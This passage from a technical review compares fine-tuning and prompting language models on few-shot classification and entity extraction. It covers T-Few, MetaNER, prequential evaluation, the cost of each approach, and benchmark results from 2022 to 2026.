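T-Few, which fine-tunes T0 on a few labelled examples, beat a model 16 times its size by nearly six points. T0 had already matched that larger model without any examples. On these figures, T0's earlier training made up for its smaller size, and the labelled examples added 5.5 points.

However, the published average for T0 is probably too high. Liu and colleagues also list a score for each test set, and T0's scores average 62.5%. Averaging the scores for T-Few and the larger GPT-3 in the same way reproduces their published averages. If 62.5% is correct, T0 without examples was about four points behind the larger GPT-3, and fine-tuning added nearly ten points.

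Multitask training still explains much of the result. T5+LM, which has the same size and architecture as T0 but no multitask training, scored only 49.6% even with demonstrations. T0's accuracy fell as Liu and colleagues added demonstrations to the prompt, probably because its multitask training prompts contained none, so they couldn't compare prompting and fine-tuning on T0 itself. The experiment therefore compares two complete systems and can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

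The nine datasets also weren't a fully independent test, because Liu and colleagues had used them, with a smaller version of T0, to choose the recipe's losses and parameter-efficient method. Their second test, RAFT, is more independent. It has 11 practical classification tasks, each with 50 labelled examples, no validation set and hidden test labels. T-Few scored 75.8%, ahead of a human baseline of 73.5% and prompted GPT-3 at 62.7%. Two earlier fine-tuning methods, at 69.6% and 66.9%, also beat GPT-3, so fine-tuning's advantage on RAFT did not depend on T0 alone.

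T-Few beat the human baseline on seven of the 11 tasks. It was 12 points ahead at spotting unfair terms of service but nearly 14 points behind at recognising hateful tweets. Banking77 sorts customers' questions into 77 categories, so 50 examples can't include one of each. For this task, Liu and colleagues listed all the labels in the input and turned off the unlikelihood loss, which needed too much memory. T-Few scored 69.5% on it, compared with 29.9% for GPT-3.

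### Choosing settings without a validation set

Teams normally choose a learning rate and a number of epochs by holding back some labelled data as a validation set, training with several settings and keeping the best. If the health team held back five of its ten sentences, it would halve its training data, and each validation sentence would account for 20 percentage points of the score. Cross-validation wastes less data because it splits the examples into parts, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out and repeats this for every part. With ten parts, though, each combination of settings needs ten training runs.

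Bornschein and colleagues use prequential evaluation, a statistical method from the 1980s in which the model predicts each example before training on it. The health team would evaluate one combination of settings as follows.

1. Put the ten sentences in a random order and start with the original model.
2. Have the model predict the entities in the first sentence, and record the loss.
3. Train on that sentence for a chosen number of gradient steps.
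4. Predict the second sentence with the updated model, record the loss, and train on that sentence too. Bornschein and colleagues also mix in earlier examples at this stage.
5. Continue to the tenth sentence and average the ten losses.

The team repeats this with each combination of settings, keeping the sentences in the same order, and chooses the combination with the lowest average. In symbols, the score is

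−(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θᵢ₋₁),

where θᵢ₋₁ stands for the parameters after training on the first i − 1 examples. Suppose two settings lead the model to give the correct answers these probabilities on the first five sentences.

| Setting | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 1.33 |

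Setting A is the safer choice. Setting B learns faster from the first sentence, but by the fourth the model assigns high probability to a wrong answer, and that one mistake accounts for nearly half of B's total loss.

Each combination needs one run, and the winning run has already trained on all ten sentences, so its final parameters are ready to use. Recording the loss takes almost no extra computation because the first gradient step calculates it anyway. But the average includes predictions the model made after very little training, so it tends to understate the final model's performance. The team still needs separate test sentences to measure that.

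Ten losses are also a weak basis for choosing among many settings. Bornschein and colleagues searched 15 combinations for each task, and the search helped more with more data. It raised their 9-billion-parameter model's average from 49.8% to 52.8% with 30 examples, and from 60.2% to 69.7% with 150. Ordinary training on shuffled examples, with one setting for all tasks, did about as well (53.2% and 68.1%), but they had picked that setting using test scores, which a real team wouldn't have. With ten sentences, the health team would probably do better to copy a recipe that has worked on many tasks with the same model.

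### Overfitting and variation between runs

A model overfits when it learns details of the training examples that don't carry over to new text. During a training run, the loss on the training sentences keeps falling while the loss on held-out sentences levels off and then rises. Training accuracy alone can't reveal overfitting, since a model trained 800 times on the same ten sentences will probably label all ten correctly. The health team's model might always mark "cancer", which was in the training data, but miss an unseen term like "measles".

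The team can respond by stopping earlier, lowering the learning rate or training fewer parameters. To choose when to stop, it needs checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training, and labelled text to compare them on, ideally from the source where it will use the model. Google Cloud can save a checkpoint after each epoch. When Mosbach and colleagues chose checkpoints by in-distribution accuracy, only their largest models did well on out-of-distribution data. Smaller models also did well when the checkpoints were chosen by out-of-distribution accuracy.

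In three runs with a 13-billion-parameter model, 50 out-of-distribution examples were enough to tell good checkpoints from bad ones. Accuracy on those 50 correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on the whole test set. But 50 sentences would be five times the health team's entire training set.

Fine-tuning results also vary between runs, which a team can see only by training more than once. The runs differ in their seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, such as which examples it draws and in what order. Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned seven sizes of model on each of ten different sets of 16 examples. On QQP, a task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, only 10 of the 70 resulting models did better than always giving the more common answer.

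T-Few was steadier, but not on every task. Across different sets of training examples, the middle half of its results spanned 0.3 percentage points on a story-completion dataset and 8.0 points on the third part of ANLI, a difficult inference dataset. A team that trained only once on ANLI could easily mistake the effect of a lucky set of examples for a better method.

Training with several seeds helps to distinguish an unlucky seed from overfitting. If one run fails and the others do well on the same held-out sentences, the seed was probably unlucky. If every run labels the training sentences perfectly but does badly on the held-out ones, overfitting is more likely. The team should report the average and range over all seeds, because picking the seed with the best test score makes the result look better than it is.

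### When fine-tuning costs less than prompting

Liu and colleagues estimate that T-Few needs less than a thousandth of the computation per query that prompted GPT-3 needs. GPT-3 takes about 32 times as much computation per token as T0, the model T-Few fine-tunes, and the demonstrations make GPT-3's input about 40 times as long. For a team choosing between prompting and fine-tuning the same model, only the difference in input length applies.

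Liu and colleagues' figures are enough to work out when fine-tuning pays for itself. Their typical task had 41 labelled examples. Each took 98 tokens as a demonstration, and a query took 103 tokens, including all the possible answers. Training costs about three times as much computation per token as making predictions, because the model also has to calculate gradients and not just run forwards. Measured in tokens processed at prediction time, the costs are:

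training: 1,000 steps × 8 examples × 103 tokens × 3 = 2,472,000

demonstrations, for each query: 41 × 98 = 4,018

break-even point: 2,472,000 / 4,018 ≈ 615 queries

For 4,000 queries, prompting would take the equivalent of 16.5 million tokens and fine-tuning 2.9 million, including the training.

The break-even point depends on the number of demonstrations and training runs. With only ten demonstrations of the same length, the prompt adds 980 tokens per query, and fine-tuning breaks even after about 2,500 queries. If the team also trains with five seeds, it breaks even after about 12,600 queries, well above the team's 4,000 sentences.

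Prompt caching, which reuses the model's stored results for the demonstrations, can greatly raise the break-even point for fine-tuning. If reuse were free, a prompted query would cost about the same as a query to the fine-tuned model, and fine-tuning would never recover its training cost. In practice, a provider may charge a reduced price for cached tokens, so the table shows the break-even point for 41 demonstrations at several possible prices.

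| Price of a cached token, as a share of the full price | Queries before fine-tuning pays off |
|---|---|
| 100% (no caching) | 615 |
| 50% | 1,230 |
| 25% | 2,461 |
| 10% | 6,152 |
| 0% | never |

For a job of 4,000 queries, fine-tuning is cheaper only if cached tokens cost more than about 15% of the full price.

Caching doesn't suit retrieved demonstrations, and it doesn't work at all for models like T0, which process the demonstrations differently depending on the query. Liu and colleagues estimate that storing the results for 32 demonstrations of 512 tokens each would take 144 gigabytes of memory for GPT-3. At the same rate, the 4,018 tokens in this example would take about 35 gigabytes.

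The team can work out the cost in money by replacing the factor of three with the ratio of the provider's training-token price to its input-token price. Google Cloud counts training tokens by multiplying the size of the dataset by the number of epochs, so many passes over a small dataset can still produce a large token count. Even so, the cost may be small. Liu and colleagues' training took half an hour on one A100, a data-centre GPU, and would have cost about $2 in 2022. For a single job of 4,000 sentences, the staff time spent on labelling and testing will probably cost far more than the computation, so the break-even point matters more to a service that labels text every day.

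## Extracting new entity types: the same model prompted and fine-tuned

If neither method takes much computation, the health team's choice depends mainly on accuracy. The T-Few experiments can't show which method is more accurate, because T0 did worse when its prompt contained demonstrations. A fair comparison needs one model that can use the same labelled sentences either in its prompt or for fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues built such a model, MetaNER, for named entity recognition and tested it with one or five examples of each label type.

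### How MetaNER learned to use demonstrations

MetaNER starts from T5-v1.1-large, a model with 770 million parameters whose encoder reads a text and whose decoder writes the answer. Chen and colleagues then meta-trained it, training it on many small tasks that each have their own demonstrations. They made the tasks from Wikipedia articles, whose links lead to entries in Wikidata, a public database that records what kind of thing each entry describes. This let them label each linked name with its Wikidata category without human annotation. After removing ambiguous categories and those with fewer than 100,000 mentions, they had 2,046 label types and 55 million labelled texts.

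They drew 5 million training tasks from these. Each task had ten label types, ten examples of each type and one further text for the model to label. Some of the further texts contained none of the ten types, so the model was also trained to give an empty answer.

Type anonymisation made the model rely on the demonstrations. Chen and colleagues gave each type name in a task an 80% chance of being replaced by one of 99 numbered placeholders. In the health team's prompt, the types to extract might then be "type 12" and "type 40", with a demonstration that labels "Cancer" as type 12.

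Meta-training also pushes the prompted model to behave like a fine-tuned one. For each task, it does the following.

1. Give the encoder the instruction, the demonstrations and the new text. Keep the vectors it computes for the instruction and the text, and ignore those for the demonstrations.
2. Copy the encoder and fine-tune the copy on the demonstrations for one gradient step.
3. Give the copy the instruction and the text without the demonstrations, and keep its vectors too.
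4. Update the original encoder so that its vectors move closer to the copy's.

The copy has the demonstrations in its parameters, while the original has them in its prompt. Bringing the vectors together therefore trains the original to get from reading the demonstrations what the copy got from a training step. If Fᵢ is the original's vector for token i and F′ᵢ is the copy's, the loss is their average distance over the n tokens of the instruction and the k tokens of the text:

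L_meta = (1/(n + k)) Σ ‖Fᵢ − F′ᵢ‖

The full training loss is α L_meta + L_extraction, where α sets the weight of L_meta. L_extraction is the usual penalty for giving the correct list of entities a low probability.

Chen and colleagues added an exercise made from unlabelled text. They hid a phrase in one sentence, such as "like" in a comment about a film, and gave it a placeholder type. The model then had to find the matching phrase in another sentence, such as "I do not like it". This made the tasks much more varied. Meta-training took one to three days on a single A100 GPU.

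### Prompted and fine-tuned scores

Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on CoNLL03, a set of news stories with four entity types, and WNUT17, a set of social media posts. They counted examples per label type and averaged ten repetitions of each experiment. To fine-tune MetaNER, they trained it on the few examples until it stopped improving. The table gives micro-F1 scores. It also includes plain T5, which is the same model without meta-training, and BERT-large, an older model that tags words.

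| Model and method | CoNLL03, 1-shot | CoNLL03, 5-shot | WNUT17, 1-shot | WNUT17, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaNER, prompted | 57.40 | 63.45 | 31.59 | 36.52 |
| MetaNER, fine-tuned | 61.51 | 72.70 | 39.68 | 47.26 |
| Plain T5, prompted | 38.61 | 44.90 | 25.52 | 26.32 |
| Plain T5, fine-tuned | 11.65 | 42.13 | 12.51 | 39.54 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 14.66 | 52.43 | 8.95 | 32.77 |

Fine-tuned MetaNER beat prompted MetaNER in all four tests. The gap grew with more examples, from about 4 to 9 points on CoNLL03 and from 8 to nearly 11 on WNUT17.

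Plain T5, by contrast, scored only about 12 when fine-tuned on one example per type, far below the 39 and 26 it reached when prompted. Fine-tuned BERT-large, which needs a new output layer, did no better. With five examples per type, prompting plain T5 was still slightly better on CoNLL03, but fine-tuning it was 13 points better on WNUT17.

With one example per type, meta-training for extraction affected scores much more than the choice between prompting and fine-tuning did. Meta-training raised the fine-tuned T5's score by 50 points on CoNLL03 and 27 on WNUT17, while fine-tuning MetaNER instead of prompting it changed its score by only 4 to 8 points. With five examples per type on WNUT17, meta-training raised the fine-tuned score by 8 points, and fine-tuning MetaNER instead of prompting it added 11.

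If a team plans to fine-tune, the model's prior training on extraction data doesn't need to include demonstrations. SDNet and UIE, two earlier extractors that also trained on large amounts of extraction data but without demonstrations, scored 71.40 and 67.62 on CoNLL03 after fine-tuning on five examples per type, close to MetaNER's 72.70.

Chen and colleagues also prompted MetaNER on disease names in medical abstracts (NCBI-disease) and on financial filings. Its average score over all four datasets was 47.60, compared with 43.91 for GPT-NeoX-20B, a general model 26 times its size. They didn't report fine-tuned scores for these two datasets, so the experiment lacks the comparison most relevant to the health team.

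### Which parts of the meta-training helped

Chen and colleagues measured what each part of MetaNER contributed by training versions without that part and prompting them with five examples per type. The scores below come from development data, so they differ a little from the test scores.

| Version | CoNLL03 F1 | Disease F1 | Disease precision | Disease recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MetaNER | 64.34 | 43.79 | 54.96 | 36.85 |
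| Without the fine-tuned copy | 62.77 | 36.28 | 38.27 | 35.26 |
| Without the hidden-phrase exercise | 63.77 | 35.67 | 37.54 | 34.82 |
| Without type anonymisation | 61.93 | 40.48 | 47.47 | 35.30 |

Removing any one part lowered the score on news by less than 3 points. On disease names, removing the copy or the hidden-phrase exercise lowered it by about 8 points, almost entirely because precision fell. These two parts mostly kept the model from marking things that weren't diseases, and did little to help it find more of the real ones.

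Even the full version found only 37% of the disease names, and 45% of the names it marked were wrong. A health agency could hardly use those results without checking them by hand.

### Does the gap show a trade-off?

Chen and colleagues believe the gap comes from the generalisation-specialisation trade-off, but they didn't test the fine-tuned model on a different label set to see what it had lost. The prompted and fine-tuned versions also differed in other ways that could have produced some of the gap.

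One difference between the two models is that the fine-tuned one took as many gradient steps on the examples as it needed, while the prompted one was meta-trained to imitate a copy that had taken only one. Chen and colleagues chose one step to save time and expected more steps to work better. A prompted model that had learned to imitate a fully trained copy might have come closer to the fine-tuned model.

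Fine-tuning also included a "rejection mechanism", which trains the model to recognise when a type is absent from a text. Chen and colleagues also seem to have kept the placeholder label names when they prompted MetaNER, but used ordinary names when they trained it without demonstrations. If so, only the fine-tuned model could use the meaning of a label such as "person".

The same experiments allow a rough check against CONTaiNER, a model with a very different design from MetaNER. CONTaiNER labels a word by comparing the word's internal vector with those of labelled examples, and it can do this with or without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised its scores by 3 to 5 points on the same four tests, only about half as much as it raised MetaNER's in the 5-shot tests.

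The test types were probably not new to MetaNER either. A list of 2,046 common Wikidata categories almost certainly includes people, places and organisations, and Chen and colleagues describe no step that removed types matching the test sets. Golde and colleagues found that more than 80% of test types had already occurred in some extraction training sets, which makes this a serious concern. The overlap can't explain the gap by itself, because both versions of MetaNER had the same meta-training. But it makes the scores weak evidence of how well MetaNER would extract a type like "group 4 events", which exists only in the agency's handbook.

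The trade-off is therefore a reasonable guess about why fine-tuning won, but the experiment is only consistent with it and doesn't prove it. A team can also fine-tune a model on its own label set while keeping demonstrations in the prompt, so it doesn't have to choose between a fully general model and one that ignores demonstrations.

### Texts with nothing to extract

Unlike a classifier, an extraction model has to determine how many answers each text contains, if any. In experiments from 2022 and 2023, prompted models had a lot of trouble with this.

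In *Thinking about GPT-3 In-Context Learning for Biomedical IE?*, Jiménez Gutiérrez, McNeal and colleagues (2022) compared the original GPT-3 with three much smaller models fine-tuned on 100 labelled examples. For each query, they prompted GPT-3 with up to ten similar examples from the same 100. Over five biomedical entity datasets, GPT-3's average F1 was 51.5, compared with 67 to 68 for the fine-tuned models. The gap can't be attributed to the method alone, because the models also differed and each GPT-3 prompt contained at most a tenth of the labelled examples.

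On one dataset of disease names, where up to half the sentences mention no disease, GPT-3 found only 35% of the diseases. When Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues removed those sentences, GPT-3 found 59%. Its F1 rose from 43.6 to 59.8, while that of the fine-tuned RoBERTa-large rose only from 67.7 to 70.4, so the gap between them fell from 24 points to 11.

They then measured the effect of adding one more empty demonstration to a prompt. The probability of an empty answer rose from 19.4% to 49.1% for sentences with no disease, as it should, but it also rose from 15.8% to 40.9% for sentences that did mention one. The extra demonstration mostly made GPT-3 answer "nothing" more often, whether or not that was correct. The health team still needs an empty demonstration to show the format, but it should check recall before and after adding one.

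In relation extraction, the task of finding how two named things are connected, GPT-3 made the opposite error. Most pairs of drugs in a text have no stated interaction, yet GPT-3 rarely answered "none". On a dataset of drug interactions, fewer than 10% of the interactions it reported were correct. In one case, it treated a statement that several drugs "would be expected to behave similarly" as an interaction between two of them.

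### Finding the right words

A prompted model may also return words that aren't an entity, or text that isn't in the sentence. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues made the second error less common by making GPT-3 strongly favour words from the input sentence. In a smaller test on disease names, this raised recall from 31.3% to 50.9%. Precision fell from 66.7% to 42.5%, partly because without this change they had discarded any answer that wasn't in the sentence, which removed many mistakes. F1 rose by about 4 points.

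*Large Language Model Is Not a Good Few-shot Information Extractor* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2023) compared prompted models with small fine-tuned ones on nine extraction datasets. With five examples per type, ChatGPT scored 77.8 on CoNLL03, against 52.5 for the small models. It matched them on OntoNotes, which has 18 types, and scored 55.5 to their 59.4 on FewNERD, which has 66. Its large lead on CoNLL03 is partly due to weak baselines, since fine-tuned MetaNER had scored 72.70 there with the same number of examples per type, though on a larger test sample.

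Ma and colleagues found that many of the errors were false positives, in which models chose the wrong span boundaries or gave answers that made no sense. One model labelled "died" as a person and "of" as an organisation. Fine-tuned models rarely make such mistakes because their training data includes many words that aren't entities.

This led Ma and colleagues to combine the two methods. A small fine-tuned model labels everything first, and its confident labels are kept. For each uncertain case, a large prompted model receives the small model's three most likely labels as a multiple-choice question. For example, the options for "The New Yorker" in a sentence might be a broadcast programme, a written work, a media organisation or none of these. The large model handled only 0.5% to 10% of cases. With InstructGPT as the large model, average F1 was 2.4 points higher than with the fine-tuned model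 alone.

The small model's filtering was essential. In a version without demonstrations, the system scored 62.4 on FewNERD when GPT-4 judged only the uncertain cases, but 12.5 when it judged every candidate. On a dataset of events, the same change lowered the score from 66.5 to 5.4. GPT-4 could choose between plausible labels, but it gave labels to far too many candidates that should have had none.

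### Rules that a few examples don't convey

Annotators often follow long written rules, and a few demonstrations can show only some of them. The guidelines for labelling events in ACE 2005, a collection of news and conversations, run to 77 pages. In *When does In-context Learning Fall Short and Why?*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested six models on 18 tasks with detailed rules like these, mostly using eight demonstrations in total. GPT-4 scored 42.3 on ACE 2005 entities, less than half the best fine-tuned result of 89.5. On FewNERD, which has 66 entity types, it scored 52.2 with eight demonstration sentences.

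Peng and colleagues examined a sample of GPT-4's errors. In about 29% of them, GPT-4 had interpreted a type differently from the annotators. It labelled 87% of money-transfer events as the more general "transaction". In another 56%, it ignored the context or missed an important word, such as "tractor" in a sentence about a "John Deere 435". The researchers also took 50 cases that GPT-4 had got right and edited the text so that the correct label changed. GPT-4 still gave its old answer in 27.

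Peng and colleagues tried putting more of the rules in the prompt by adding detailed type descriptions, which they tested on 100 examples from each of five tasks. Scores fell slightly on four tasks and rose from 31.2 to 36.9 on the fifth, ACE 2005 events. They concluded that long prompts don't help, but the improvement came on the task with the 77-page guidelines, and 100 examples are too few to give the small losses much weight.

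They also tested one model, the 20-billion-parameter FLAN-UL2, with both prompting and fine-tuning. It scored 43.0 on CoNLL03 and 4.7 on ACE 2005 entities when prompted, and 92.5 and 89.3 when fine-tuned. But fine-tuning used the full training sets, which for CoNLL03 is about 14,000 sentences. The result therefore shows that the model could learn the tasks, but not which method makes better use of the same few examples.

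Another test is consistent with the MetaNER results about preparation. Peng and colleagues trained FLAN-UL2 on the tasks other than the one they would test, then prompted it with instructions alone. Its score on FewNERD rose from 1.8 to 38.7, although the training had covered almost none of FewNERD's 66 entity types.

### Small open models in 2026

Newer open models still struggle with entity types that have unusual definitions. In *BCL*, Liu and colleagues gave four open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters a single demonstration. The models scored 60 to 66 on CoNLL03, but only 27 to 41 on ACE 2005. Adding subcategories to explain each label raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on ACE 2005 from 41.0 to 53.1. On GENIA, a biomedical dataset, the subcategories slightly lowered two of the four models' scores.

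The method needs labelled data to choose good subcategories. With 1% of the CoNLL03 training set, about 140 sentences, it brought a 7-billion-parameter model to 69.1. Fine-tuned MetaNER reached 72.70 with 20 examples, five for each of the four types. The tests may not match exactly, but MetaNER, a much smaller model already trained for extraction, seems to have used its labels more effectively.

Showing a model past mistakes can also help. *LC-ICL* (You, Yan and Zhao, 2026) first ran Llama models on 2,500 labelled training sentences. A second model compared each answer with the correct one and named the kind of error. For each new query, the most similar of these error cases were then added to the prompt, alongside similar correct examples.

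On NCBI-disease, the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 40.4 with no demonstrations and 38.2 with correct demonstrations, so correct demonstrations alone didn't help. Adding the labelled mistake raised the score to 56.4. The 8-billion-parameter Llama did best with no demonstrations. You et al. didn't fine-tune either model, though a team with 2,500 labelled sentences could easily do so. Their method would be most useful to a team that can't change the model's parameters.

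### Relation extraction from one example

Relation extraction remains difficult, but prompting has overtaken some older fine-tuned methods. In *Structured Semantic Information Helps Retrieve Better Examples for In-Context Learning*, Chakma, Surdeanu and Blanco (2026) tested models on FS-TACRED, where each task has five relations and one example of each. None of the five relations holds in 97% of the queries, so the benchmark severely tests whether a model can answer "none".

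They split each query into five yes-or-no questions, one per relation, and first removed any relation that didn't fit the kinds of entity involved. "Place of birth", for example, needs a person and a place. This check removed 86% of the candidates. Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, then scored 35.4, compared with 24.8 for the best earlier fine-tuned method. Asking about all five relations in one question gave much lower scores.

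The earlier methods used much smaller models, such as BERT, so the result doesn't show that prompting beats fine-tuning on the same model. With Qwen3-4B, prompting with the one example scored only 22.0. Qwen3-14B also performed poorly in absolute terms, since 68% of the relations it reported were wrong.

Chakma and colleagues tried to improve the prompts by adding examples without human labels. Paraphrases of the original example lowered Qwen3-14B's score to 31.2, while a mixture of examples written by the model and real sentences with similar grammatical structure raised it to 39.4. A team with only one example of an entity type may therefore get better results by adding varied sentences than by paraphrasing that example.

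*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models with under a billion parameters rival frontier models, the most capable ones available, on general and literary relation extraction. The result is useful to a team with plenty of training data. However, the frontier models had no labelled examples in their prompts, so the paper doesn't compare fine-tuning on a set of examples with putting the same examples in a prompt.

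### Using a prompted model to make training data

A team can also use a few labelled sentences to produce many more. In *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) put 100 human-labelled sentences in the prompt of DeepSeek-V3, a large open model. They had it label 2,000 more sentences, then fine-tuned a BERT model on the results. They did this for five subjects, from music to politics.

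Prompting DeepSeek-V3 directly with the 100 sentences gave an average F1 of 79.4. The small model trained on DeepSeek-V3's labels scored over 5 points higher. Part of this improvement may come from better labels, because Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 recheck the least certain half of its answers for false entities, missing entities and wrong types, but did not do this when prompting it directly. Even so, the team would need human labels for only 100 sentences and would end up with a small model that is cheap to run.

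### Frontier models against tuned extractors

The closest thing to a current comparison is *IntLawNER* (Skura, Bouffanais and Wernli, 2026), a study in international law that labelled 2,987 sentences from court decisions and United Nations resolutions with seven entity types. Several types depend more on legal status than on wording. For example, a treaty binds the states that sign it and "soft law" doesn't, but either may have "declaration" in its title. Rules also determine where each entity begins and ends. "Article 38, paragraph 5, of the Rules of Court" counts as two entities, while a case citation of more than 30 tokens counts as one.

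They gave nine large models definitions of the types and five demonstrations in total, chosen by hand to show the difficult distinctions. They fine-tuned two smaller models on about 2,100 sentences.

| System | Labelled sentences used | Micro-F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, prompted | 5 | 87.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted | 5 | 87.1 |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 5 | 86.1 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | about 2,100 | 84.9 |
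| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 5 | 84.2 |
| Legal-BERT, fine-tuned | about 2,100 | 82.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, prompted | 0 | 79.3 |
| GLiNER, no training on these types | 0 | 24.3 |

The best prompted models matched or slightly beat XLM-RoBERTa, which was fine-tuned on about 400 times as many sentences. This lead could be chance, because XLM-RoBERTa's average score lies at the edge of the two best models' confidence intervals. The examples in the prompt helped most with soft law, where they raised Claude Opus 4.6's F1 from 17.5 to 70.8. Five well-chosen examples and a set of definitions conveyed a good part of the complicated rules, although Peng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 struggled with such rules.

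GLiNER, a small extractor trained on many other entity types, looks for text that matches a label's name. This helps little when the label depends on an institution's rules, and GLiNER's score shows this limit of general training.

The top score may be inflated because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the first draft of the labels. The human annotator accepted 89.6% of the final entities unchanged, and someone correcting a draft may leave doubtful labels alone, which would favour the model that wrote them. But Sonnet and GPT-5.5 scored almost as well, and the fine-tuned models could learn the same labelling habits from their training sentences, so this bias probably doesn't explain the whole result.

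The annotator still had to change or add 844 entities after Claude, a frontier model, drafted the labels. Claude had missed 325 of them, marked the wrong boundaries for 318, and given 201 the right boundaries but the wrong type. It often confused a court's standing rules with its decisions in individual cases. Skura and colleagues report an F1 of only 4.4 for the draft labels on standing rules, even though Claude had the full definitions.

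No published test seems to have compared a frontier model with a fine-tuned extractor given the same few examples of a new entity type. The health team could run a small one itself. It would label 100 test sentences without any model's help, put its ten labelled sentences in a frontier model's prompt, and use the same ten to fine-tune an extractor already trained on other types.

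## Comparing the two methods on equal terms

Trials like this can favour one method by accident, as many published comparisons have. Much of T-Few's lead over GPT-3, for example, came from the multitask training of its underlying model. Two studies, from 2023 and 2026, used the same models and examples and changed only the method. Both found that fine-tuning often did better, but their results on out-of-distribution data conflict.

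### What distorts a comparison

Early studies often compared models of very different sizes. Mosbach and colleagues cite Si and colleagues, who found that a prompted GPT-3 handled out-of-distribution data better than a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, which has one five-hundredth as many parameters. RoBERTa-large also trained on full datasets, while GPT-3 had only a few demonstrations. This comparison could help someone choose between those two systems, but it can't show which method generalises better.

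Too little training makes fine-tuning look worse than it is. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, point to two studies that favoured prompting, in which Yin and colleagues fine-tuned for one epoch and Awadalla and colleagues for two to five. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, the median best epoch was 7.5 for Llama-2 models, 12 for OPT and 37 for Llama-3.

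Choosing checkpoints by their test scores has the opposite effect. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 60%, and a researcher scores each on 100 test sentences. Each score has a standard error of about 5 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 67% on average. Checkpoints from one training run make many of the same mistakes, so the real inflation is usually smaller. Trying ten orders of the demonstrations and reporting the best test score inflates the result for prompting in the same way.

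A new classification head also makes the comparison less fair because its weights start out random. Using the same answer words for both methods removes this difference. Prompt wording matters as well. In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) developed a prompt on Mistral-7B and used it for all the other models. They acknowledge that different prompts might have raised the other models' scores.

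Finally, a model's pretraining, its original training on large amounts of text, may have included the test data. Pecher and colleagues found that a prompted LLaMA-3 almost matched fine-tuned models on SNIPS, a public dataset of spoken commands, but did much worse on news topics and film reviews. They suspect LLaMA-3 was trained on SNIPS but couldn't confirm it. Testing on private texts, or on texts written after the model's release, avoids this problem.

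### OPT models in 2023

Mosbach and colleagues carried out the first careful comparison of the two methods on models of the same size. They used seven OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. They gave each model 16 examples, either in its prompt or for fine-tuning, and repeated this with ten different sets of examples. Under both methods, an answer counted as correct if the model gave the right word, "Yes" or "No", a higher probability than the wrong one.

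The examples came from RTE and MNLI, two datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another. For out-of-distribution data, Mosbach and colleagues used part of HANS, a test set designed to catch models that rely on shared words. "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer" contain the same words, but neither follows from the other. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

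The table shows fine-tuned accuracy minus prompted accuracy, in percentage points, for the four largest models. The last two columns differ only in how the researchers chose the checkpoint from each fine-tuning run.

| Source of examples | Model size | In-distribution | HANS, checkpoint chosen in-distribution | HANS, checkpoint chosen on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2.7 billion | +8 | +3 | +11 |
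| RTE | 6.7 billion | +1 | +12 | +15 |
| RTE | 13 billion | 0 | +11 | +14 |
| RTE | 30 billion | +1 | −2 | +6 |
| MNLI | 2.7 billion | +8 | +1 | +4 |
| MNLI | 6.7 billion | −1 | +9 | +12 |
| MNLI | 13 billion | −3 | +8 | +11 |
| MNLI | 30 billion | −6 | 0 | +10 |

In-distribution, the larger models did about equally well with prompting and fine-tuning on RTE, but better with prompting on MNLI. On HANS, fine-tuning led by 8 to 12 points at the two middle model sizes when the checkpoint was chosen by in-distribution score, but the methods were roughly tied at 30 billion parameters.

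The 11-point lead at 13 billion parameters is less impressive than it sounds because the prompted model did barely better than guessing. Combined, Mosbach and colleagues' averages imply HANS scores of about 53% for the prompted model and 64% for the fine-tuned one. The lead disappeared at 30 billion mainly because the prompted model improved to 60.5%.

When the researchers chose checkpoints by HANS scores instead, fine-tuning led at 30 billion parameters too, by 6 and 10 points. But this gives fine-tuning labelled information about the test data that prompting doesn't get. A team could fairly choose checkpoints this way if it had labelled texts from the new source, used different ones for the final test, and used the same labels for prompting, for example to choose demonstrations.

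Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning beat prompting at 30 billion parameters on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. Their averages support this only for HANS, and only when checkpoints were chosen by their HANS performance. They also tested Pythia, another family of models, on RTE. When checkpoints were chosen by in-distribution performance, fine-tuning matched prompting on HANS at one model size and beat it by 2 to 8 points at the other four.

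### Artificial grammars in 2026

Ghosh and colleagues wanted a task that no model could have been trained on, so they generated strings of symbols from artificial grammars. In their main grammar, one unit can be "3 1" or "1 2 3", a second can be "6 5" or "6 4 5", and a third can be "9 8 7" or "8 7". Higher rules combine these units into longer sequences, such as "3 1 6 5 8 7", and then combine those sequences again. Complete strings average about 50 tokens.

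They tested 18 open models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, and ran each experiment three times. A model received up to 1,024 valid strings as examples, if its prompt length allowed. There were no instructions or label names, so the models could learn the grammar only from the examples. In a team's own work, the nearest equivalent would be a category defined entirely by its form, such as an unfamiliar system of reference codes.

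Ghosh and colleagues tested a model by checking whether it gave new valid strings a higher probability than near-misses. In the strictest version of the test, each near-miss was a valid string with one token added, deleted or replaced. A fall in the loss on valid strings was not enough to show learning, because the loss on near-misses fell too.

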